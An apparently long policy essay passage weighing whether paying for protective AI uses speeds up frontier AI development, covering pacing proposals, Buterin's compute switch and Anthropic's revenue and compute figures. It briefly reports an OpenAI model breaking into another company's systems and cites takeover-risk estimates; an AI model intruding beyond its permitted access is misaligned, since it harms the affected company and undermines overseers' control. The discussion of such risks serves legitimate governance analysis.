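Barnett's position offers little support for speeding up only some kinds of AI. When someone suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models, he replied that general-purpose AI agents would do far more for human health. He argued that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium.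 He thinks the same qualities make general agents useful and dangerous, so if he is right, a funder can't have most of the benefit without the risk.

In September 2026, several chief executives of AI companies called for slower development, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. They may have commercial motives, but people who deny that faster frontier development has downsides can no longer assume that the industry agrees with them.

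### Steady progress as protection against a sudden jump

The hardware overhang argument is also a case for advancing the frontier quickly. Its supporters say developers should use chips as they become available so that no stockpile builds up. They expect change to come gradually as a result, which would give people time to adapt.

Yudkowsky and Soares's website answers this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They point out that an AI might find ways to run more copies of itself on the same chips, and that building an AI may take far more hardware than running it. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs 100 chips to run, it can run 1,000 copies on the day training ends, even though no chip was ever idle. They add that gradual change can still be too fast. Intelligence rose from chimpanzee level to human level without a sudden break,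 yet other animals had no time to adapt to the result.

Using every chip as it becomes available would not prevent the kind of jump in the training example, which makes that example hard to answer. Limiting hardware would also keep a stockpile from forming, and Buterin has since proposed a temporary hardware pause. The overhang argument therefore shows at most that chips shouldn't pile up unused, and it gives no reason to make more of them.

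### Resilience and slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a more moderate reason to worry less about the frontier. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has those effects. For instance, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They would start from that obstacle and ask how to test drugs faster.

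They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence besides alignment. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses ways to improve resilience without restricting what AI companies may release, and why governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

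If organisations take years to absorb a new capability, getting it a week early makes little difference to them, but they benefit a lot from help absorbing protective capabilities. That makes v small and B large, and people can accept this argument without welcoming a race. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace can provide valuable time, and object only to people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself.

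Attackers, however, may adopt new models faster than hospitals do, because they don't need a purchasing committee's approval and can tolerate software that sometimes fails. Slow adoption gives people time to adjust to AI at work, but in cybersecurity it mostly delays the defenders. This strengthens the case for helping hospitals adopt protective tools and for concern about how soon the next model arrives.

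### The exceptions supporters make

None of these writers thinks that every beneficial use deserves a push. Between them they make exceptions for several kinds of application:

- Tools that automate research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt ask for a comparison of costs and benefits, because the methods may carry over to research on AI itself.
- Tools for coordination and commitment. Forethought warns that a small group could use them to seize and keep power, that people could use them to make credible threats, and that humanity could bind itself to bad choices.
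- Military and attack technology. Buterin wants to discourage technology that favours attackers. He readily sees the good that American military technology can do in defending Ukraine, but he is ambivalent about enthusiasm for such technology in general, because it seems to assume that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side in most conflicts.
- Products that make AI look safer than it is. The writer of the reply to Conjecture criticises OpenAI for keeping its models closed and filtering their behaviour, which may leave the public complacent.

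These exceptions cover four of Forethought's own nine examples, three of which are coordination tools and the fourth the automation of AI safety research. Forethought thinks automating safety research could decide whether humanity keeps control of AI, so the application with perhaps the largest benefit is also among those most likely to speed up frontier AI development. The claim that defensive deployment is "nearly always" worth it fits patching software and screening for pathogens much better than it fits the whole list.

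Even a plainly protective tool helps only if it works where people use it. The American health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. B may be negative for a tool like that, in which case pushing hospitals to adopt it sooner would do harm even if the push had no effect on the race.

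The same danger exists on a larger scale. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can guard against the risks. Software that can install a patch on every infusion pump in a hospital can also install a faulty one on all of them. A funder who wants hospitals protected sooner should therefore pay for testing and a way to undo bad updates, as well as the tool itself.

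## The case for doing it only with restraint on the frontier

Some people want protective uses of AI sooner but also think the time before very capable AI arrives is valuable. They would speed up chosen uses only if someone also slows the frontier, or stops the money and know-how from those uses from reaching it. In the comparison B − vt, restraint makes t smaller, or even negative. It can also make B larger, because a patching tool protects a hospital for longer if attackers' AI improves slowly.

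Restraint in turn needs defensive work, because a pause probably won't last. Buterin thinks what is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. If nobody repaired software or prepared to make vaccines during a pause, the world would face the same danger a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar point about research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. But he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

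### Buterin's liability rules and hardware switch

In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, Buterin asked what rules he would support if his critics in AI safety were right that powerful AI might be only a few years away. He was wary of most regulation. A Californian bill, SB-1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for $6 million. He also thought militaries were the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their militaries from safety rules.

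Buterin first proposed liability, which would let people harmed by AI sue the user, the deployer who offers the AI as a service, or the developer who built it. He would put as much of the burden as possible on users, because they decide what the AI does, and liable users would demand tools that follow instructions rather than systems that act on their own. But a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so Buterin would hold deployers and developers liable too.

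He also suggested making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks. A hospital might then owe damages if an AI took over its unpatched infusion pumps during an attack, so it would have a reason to patch them even without a grant. However, if the hospital bought its protection from a frontier developer, the rule would send more money into the race. Liability also deters only people who expect to be around to pay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei says he wants to keep liability alongside regulation because he doesn't think liability can ensure safety alone.

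If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He sketched a switch that would do this.

1. Manufacturers fit new industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that can stop it from running. They leave consumer devices alone.
2. Every week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature, a code that only its owner can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the three has no military ties.
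3. The chip obtains the signatures over the internet and lets the hardware run for another week only if all three are valid.
4. If one body withholds its signature, all the hardware stops.

The same signatures work on any machine with the chip, so those that keep a hospital's server running also keep an army's running. A government could exempt its army from a law, but to escape the switch it would need hardware without the chip, which random inspections might discover. Buterin added that the chip could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, which would make it harder to pass them secretly to a favoured user.

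The switch would affect only hardware built after manufacturers adopted it, so governments would have to introduce it years before they needed it. It would also stop beneficial uses that run in data centres, such as software that patches hospital equipment, along with the training of the next model. The remaining 1 to 10% of compute would presumably be mostly in smaller machines, so defenders would need to have tools ready that run on ordinary computers before the pause began.

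### Slowing development while people keep using AI

*AI 2040* tries to avoid that sacrifice. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 and presents its scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040 and to verify that both comply. Companies publish all their AI research, which makes cheating easier to spot and gives them less reason to hurry for an advantage they would have to share.

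Meanwhile, people would use AI more widely than they do now. A summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists this broad diffusion among the plan's main elements and says economic output might double every year despite the slowdown. An economy growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. The forecast is speculative. Such growth would also be dangerous, because a country that left the agreement could switch a huge stock of computers from serving customers to building superintelligence.

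Soon afterwards, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules that the United States could adopt alone. One would require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.

This rule would weaken the link between customers' fees and the race but not break it. Suppose a company normally uses half its chips to develop better models, and fees from hospitals and other customers pay for 100,000 more. Without the rule, 50,000 of the new chips would go to development. With the rule, 5,000 would, or the equivalent of about 10,000 if the safety research also advances capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project assumes. Developers would also have to promise not to train on their customers' data, so that a hospital's use of a model didn't help improve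 the next one. As a stopgap, the government could raise the customers' share to 100%. Fees then couldn't pay for any training while the rule lasted, though companies could save the money for later.

Another proposal would let developers use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could still use the newest models. A hospital might repair its software with a model that the developer's own engineers couldn't yet use to build a successor. Auditors inside the company would have to decide which work counted as AI research, which may be hard when AI research and other work both consist of writing code.

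### What developers have agreed to

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing everyone down together.

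According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI offered to contribute, alongside other developers, to work led by the US government. After an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, Altman said that slower development might be needed to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His reasoning is close to the argument for combining restraint with defence.

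In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on the pace of development agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Amodei sought a waiver from American competition law so that companies could coordinate. Earlier that month, the sponsors of state AI laws in New York, Illinois and California had asked for more. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it.

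Anthropic went somewhat further in November. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it immediately. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

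In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated that 14-day waits over six generations of models would add up to 84 days of delay. He recognises that this overstates the delay, because research can continue with older models during each wait. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so even if its competitors don't.

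### Beneficial uses that don't pay for the next model

A funder who can't slow the frontier can still choose how to support a beneficial use.

A team that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, pays no fee to a frontier developer and can't lose the tool to a later price rise. This prevents most of the funding that beneficial uses would otherwise give frontier developers, but it doesn't prevent dangerous skills from spilling over, because attackers can download the same model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Buterin nevertheless favours broader access to such models, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

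Renting an older model from a frontier developer still brings the developer money, but gives it less reason to be first with a new one. An older model may be good enough for sorting disease reports. Using one to find software flaws is riskier, because an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the older one misses.

Giving defenders early access to a new model temporarily limits the spillover of skills, because attackers have to wait. A 60-day head start would do little for hospitals, though, if their average wait for a critical update stayed at 491 days. Even if defenders wrote a patch on the first day, the average hospital would install it 431 days after attackers got the model. Early access is more useful to a software company that can update its customers' machines overnight. But early access leaves the money route open and may widen the political one, because a developer can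 present each new model as something defenders urgently need.

Funding for datasets, testing and staff gives frontier developers no direct revenue, and the added staff can shorten the 491 days directly. But a dataset of software flaws could also help attackers or train the next frontier model, and good data may increase developers' sales by making the models they rent out more useful. A funder can reduce these spillovers by restricting access to sensitive data, but this would shut out some defenders.

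Buterin wants much more public funding of this kind. He complains that companies own the leading projects in vaccines and several other defensive fields, which damages public trust and turns attention to which team will win. Under his "deep funding" scheme, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a given result. Competing AI models then extend those judgements to the many pairs no juror has seen. The method could direct money to obscure software that many other tools depend on, but it doesn't control who uses that software.

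None of these choices would do much to reduce rivalry between states, because quick adoption may alarm a rival government whether hospitals rent the models or download them.

### Whether defence should wait for restraint

Restraint may not be achievable. Buterin himself thinks slowing technology down can't work forever outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats gets ahead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. So without China's agreement, the United States could gain about a year at most. The group still thinks that would be worthwhile. In its illustrative figures, careful regulation lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead.

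If defenders had to wait for an agreement that never came, hospitals would lose protection with no benefit. The importance of the wait depends on the application. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which each lost day subtracts 40 points, with the added assumption that restraint cuts the number of days to a quarter.

| Use | Benefit (B) | Days brought forward without restraint | Net value without restraint | Net value with restraint |
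|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Hospital patching tool | 100 | 1 | 60 | 90 |
| Tool that automates research | 100 | 4 | −60 | 60 |

Only the research tool should wait for restraint on the frontier. Restraint makes the patching tool more valuable, but that tool is already worth having, and the filters are unrelated to the race. Requiring restraint is therefore sensible for uses close to AI research but too strict for most others.

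People who fear the race more have the opposite worry, that governments and companies will do the defensive work but never restrain frontier development. Few people object to protecting hospitals, but slowing the frontier requires competitors to give up money and power together. Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all and notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it. The six-week delay is evidence of some willingness to make sacrifices, but developers have so far made the largest steps conditional on what other developers do or on the law.

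Another plan, which the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C", deliberately postpones restraint. Safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before less careful companies catch up. Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is effectively the same as an openly domineering race, in which "the good guys" hurry to get there first. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but "also accelerates the field".

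Governments could make defence and restraint harder to separate by putting both into the same rule. Requiring a minimum share of compute to go to customers does this, because it frees computers for hospitals by taking them away from frontier development. On a smaller scale, a health department could buy protective AI only from developers that accept outside evaluators and a waiting period. If no developer accepted, the department could still pay for open-weight tools and the staff to install them.

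## Whether revenue from AI use speeds up frontier development

When a hospital pays for an AI patching tool, its money can bring frontier development forward only by passing through a series of steps.

1. People use AI and pay the developer for it.
2. The developer gains cash, and investors and lenders become more willing to supply more.
3. The developer buys or rents compute.
4. It assigns part of that compute to research.
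5. The research yields better models, which attract more customers.

*An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, describes a loop in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI". If any step is weak, the time t by which frontier development comes forward could be small even when the fees are large.

Most of the figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus in which the company disclosed its finances in October 2026, as it had to before selling shares to the public. The loop between AI revenue and AI development may matter less at Google and Meta, which can also pay for AI with advertising revenue.

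### From use to cash

Revenue from AI use has grown quickly. You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The total is somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may be slowing, since the combined figure nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

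A developer can't spend all of this revenue on research, because serving customers costs money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference, or 60 cents of every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of that compute bill went to serving customers, which works out to at most 18 cents of every dollar of revenue.

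The full cost of serving customers is probably higher. Nearly half of the revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which collect a fee (Fried, 2026, *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*). The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44%. Even on that lower estimate, a hospital that pays $100 leaves the company about $44 for research, staff and other expenses.

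Anthropic doesn't need revenue from another customer, such as a hospital, to cover its current costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, and in November it raised about $79 billion more by selling shares.

Anthropic needs future customers because it has promised to spend far more than it has. Its contracts commit it to about $900 billion of compute and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026). At its third-quarter pace, its revenue would be $68 billion a year. Anthropic told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet these obligations (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, 2026).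 Revenue therefore affects the race mostly by changing how much compute the company is willing to order and how much others will finance.

Share sales give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The November sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised revenue. If investors had applied the same ratio to one more dollar of lasting annual revenue, the company would have been worth $22 more. Anthropic sold shares worth about 5% of the company, so it would have raised a little over a dollar extra. On these assumptions, the share sale roughly doubles the effect of the customer's first yearly payment. The true effect is smaller if investors already expected the payment and had included it in the price.

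### Money that arrives before the revenue

Developers can also obtain compute long before customers pay for it. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue run rate was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

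The debt has two parts:

- About $34.5 billion is for AI chips designed by Google. A company created for this purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.
- About $15.2 billion is for five data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google bears part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

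Broadcom and Google take on these risks because they profit when developers use more of the chips. Their support made the loans larger and cheaper. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't support and 5.75% on most of the rest. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that gap, because the lenders it protects are also repaid first. Still, investors lent that $4.5 billion without the promise. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

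This weakens the critics' case against any particular customer. If lenders will finance a build-out worth more than five times a company's yearly revenue, the build-out doesn't depend on whether a few hospitals subscribe. But revenue that people confidently expect can still speed up the race before anyone has paid it. The lenders expect Anthropic to repay them, and nearly all of that money must eventually come from customers or from new investors who believe in future customers.

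Lenders' confidence can also fade. In August, Anthropic was about to secure a credit line larger than its $10 billion target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November, borrowing had become more expensive across the industry, partly because lenders feared that AI companies had taken on too much debt without a clear path to profit. Broadcom still backed a further Anthropic chip deal worth $63 billion, as Dina reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

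Large technology companies have less spare cash for such support than they once did. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June forecast that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If they have to borrow more, their lenders will care more about whether AI customers are paying.

Investors have funded smaller developers that spend far more on research compute than they earn. In the first half of 2025, the Chinese company Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and earned $27 million. At the same ratio, Anthropic would have spent about $115 billion on research compute in the third quarter of 2026, so Z.ai's funding is weak evidence of what investors would do at the frontier.

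### From money to compute

Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The quarterly figures allow a first check on whether compute follows revenue. The second-quarter figures come from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

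| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 71% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's compute spending did not follow its revenue within a single quarter. Revenue growth fell from about 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while growth in compute spending rose from about 67% to 77%. The company also fell back into an operating loss, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

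It may have followed with a delay. The third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term compute, which cost far more than the same compute under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. A company is unlikely to pay such prices unless it needs more compute than it planned for.

Amodei said in February that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" (quoted by Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Its revenue run rate then jumped from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, and Parekh wrote in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* that customers wanted more than the company could supply. Its compute spending tripled between the first quarter and the third. This episode is the strongest evidence for the claim that higher revenue leads companies to buy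 more compute, because Anthropic hadn't expected the revenue and went looking for chips after it came.

However, a developer that gains compute may take it from another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a tight market in which the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from xAI, a competing developer that is now part of SpaceX. The data centre holds the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic's customers thus paid to move chips from one frontier developer to another, which may have sped up Anthropic more than the frontier as a whole. But xAI can spend the rent on its own expansion. Payments to SpaceX may now reach $3.1 billion a month, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

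Developers can also outbid people who use chips for other purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their share starts at 20%, their compute quadruples every year and the world's triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could use more revenue to buy more compute only if the whole industry built chips and data centres faster. Developers can therefore probably turn revenue into compute more easily now than they will be able to later.

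### How much of the compute goes to research

Anthropic devotes most of its compute to research. Epoch AI put its 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of about 60% to 40%. In the first half of 2026, the latest period with available figures, the share that served customers fell below a third. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum of 70% for customers would require Anthropic to more than double that share.

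AI companies spend little of their research budgets on the training runs that produce finished models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 10% going to the final runs for released models. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data and models they never released. More money therefore mainly pays for more attempts to find out what works. Competitors who learn from those attempts may be able to reproduce the result for much less, so one company's revenue can also speed up others.

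Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI used about 12%. That week may have been unusual, and safety research may need less compute than building larger models. But if the week was typical, only about $6 of every $100 that customers' fees add to research compute would go to safety.

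Anthropic's prospectus gives little reason to expect the company to spend the money differently. It told investors that its ability to develop and offer frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. But its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so this duty may affect how Anthropic develops frontier models without diverting revenue from that work.

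More research compute tends to produce better models. Epoch AI credits growth in compute with much of the progress so far. It also says progress would continue if spending stopped growing, because companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could keep working with the compute they had.

A simple calculation turns a loss of compute into time. If a developer's compute quadruples every year and something removes a fraction x of it, the developer reaches each later level of compute with a delay, in years, of

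ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln 4

For a loss of 10%, this comes to 0.076 years, or about four weeks. Better models would be delayed by less than that if new ideas still came at the same pace, and by more if the loss also slowed the growth of compute, because the developer would then fall further behind each year.

### When customers take chips away from research

If chips are scarce, more customers may even slow research for a while, because a chip processing a hospital's request can't run an experiment at the same time.

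Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 for customers and 70,000 for research. New customers need 5,000 chips, and the developer can't get any more for a year, so research drops to 65,000. After that year, the new customers' fees pay for another 15,000 chips, which raises research to 80,000. Research now has 10,000 more chips than it had before the new customers arrived, so it makes up for the lost computing time within six months. After that, the new customers have sped up research overall.

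The new customers then delay dangerous AI if it would otherwise arrive within the year, but bring it closer if it would arrive several years later. People who fear that very little time is left therefore have less reason to worry about fees from new customers, unless the developer can borrow or rent chips immediately.

The industry couldn't buy enough compute to meet demand in 2026, even though large cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But customers' share of Anthropic's compute fell from about 40% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, when it should have risen if they had crowded out research. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, but the company also spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025.

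Developers avoided much of the conflict by finding more chips. Besides renting Colossus 1, Anthropic expanded its deals with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. OpenAI signed a deal with Amazon. Anthropic has also built software that moves work between different makes of chip and has begun leasing its own data centres, partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could keep scarce compute for themselves.

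They also got more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew only 2.6-fold. The same compute could therefore serve almost 1.8 times as many agents. Using less compute per agent leaves more chips for research.

Anthropic might have done even more research without its new customers, though the split doesn't show this. But the shortage doesn't support the hope that heavy use of AI automatically slows frontier development.

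### Which customers supply the money

Software developers and businesses supply most of the revenue. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the biggest reason for the company's growth. Its run rate had passed $2.5 billion in February. Claude Code and business customers together brought in more than half of Anthropic's revenue. You and Bye suggest that the leap in 2026 may have come from coding agents becoming good enough around the end of 2025.

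Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. Another 5 to 7%, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think many of these customers were collecting huge numbers of Claude's answers to train their own models, so some of this revenue may have come from developers trying to catch up with Anthropic.

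No developer publishes how much it earns from uses people would call protective. The available revenue categories are little help in estimating it, because a security firm that pays for Claude Code to repair hospital software counts as a coding customer. Protective uses may therefore bring in more than they appear to, but their share of revenue is probably small because coding and business software include so many other uses.

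Suppose, for illustration, that all protective uses supply 1% of a developer's revenue, and that losing this revenue would cut its compute by 1%. The formula above gives a delay of under three days, and a single programme would account for only a small part of that. If the share were 10%, the delay would be the four weeks calculated earlier, which would matter to someone who puts a high value on each day of delay.

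If protective uses bring in only a small share of developers' revenue, the complaint that they feed the race is weaker. Boycotting them would also do little to slow the race, because coding customers would keep paying for the compute. The risk is greater if a protective tool is a hospital's first purchase from a developer and leads the hospital to buy AI for billing, records and scheduling as well. A funder estimating how much money a tool brings to frontier developers should count those later purchases too, except any the hospital would have made anyway.

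### What would settle the matter

The disagreement is about research compute, so the most useful evidence would show how that compute responds to an unexpected change in revenue. Total revenue and total compute rise together at every successful developer, but a better model can raise both by attracting customers and making further research look worthwhile.

Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore an imperfect test. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to customers who disliked some of its models, and a company whose customers dislike its models has an extra reason to spend on research. A better test would be a change in revenue unrelated to model quality, such as a law that suddenly bars a large group of customers or a government that unexpectedly pays for AI in every hospital.

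Researchers would need to know how many chip-hours each developer uses for research. Spending is a poor substitute when chip prices rise by 30% in a few months. Researchers would also have to follow several developers at once, because the chips one developer gives up may go to another.

Suppose a developer's revenue came in 20% below forecast. If the developer then cut its planned research compute by nearly 20%, its frontier research would depend on customers' money, and critics would be right to count most fees as a contribution to the race. If investors and lenders filled the gap and research continued as planned, an ordinary customer's fees would contribute almost nothing to the race.

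The effect of revenue on frontier development could take years to appear. Most of Anthropic's customers pay only for what they use, but its own contracts for compute require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. If many customers suddenly left, the company would still have to pay for the chips that had been serving them, and it could use those chips for research. A sudden fall in revenue might therefore speed up frontier development at first and slow it only when the company next decided how much compute to order.

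## How much one application changes the pace

A hospital's fees don't speed up an AI developer's research if lenders would have paid for the developer's chips anyway. Because of this replaceability, only an action's counterfactual effect matters. Buying chips changes little if another customer was waiting for them. If an engineer joins a frontier developer and the next candidate would have done 90% as much, the developer gains only the remaining 10%.

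AI developers may find skilled people harder to replace than money. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his fear of AI stayed away from AI companies, because the remaining developers would take all the investment and much of the talent. Most of the slowing would come from the loss of the skilled people who stayed away. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president, but developers borrowed easily to buy chips in 2026, which supports his claim about capital.

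### One programme's fees, in hours

No published estimate covers a single protective programme, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a programme pays frontier developers $100 million a year, which is a lot given that ARPA-H's whole UPGRADE programme will pay at most $43 million.

If compute grows by a factor g every year and the programme adds a fraction f to it, developers reach each later level of compute sooner by, in years,

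ln(1 + f) / ln(g)

This is the time that ordinary growth takes to multiply compute by 1 + f. The $100 million is about 0.095% of the $105 billion run rate that You and Bye give for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The yearly growth factor of 3.5 is midway between the two companies' recent growth factors for compute spending. With these values, the result is 0.00076 years, or about seven hours.

| Case | Compute added | Time by which frontier development comes forward |
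|---|---|---|
| A tenth of UPGRADE's budget goes on model fees in one year | 0.004% | 17 minutes |
| A programme pays $100 million a year | 0.095% | 7 hours |
| Each of those dollars also draws in ten dollars of investment | 1.05% | 3 days |
| A whole sector of protective uses adds a tenth | 10% | 4 weeks |

Ten dollars of investment for each dollar of fees is deliberately high. Anthropic's November share sale suggested a little over one.

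Several assumptions make these figures too high:

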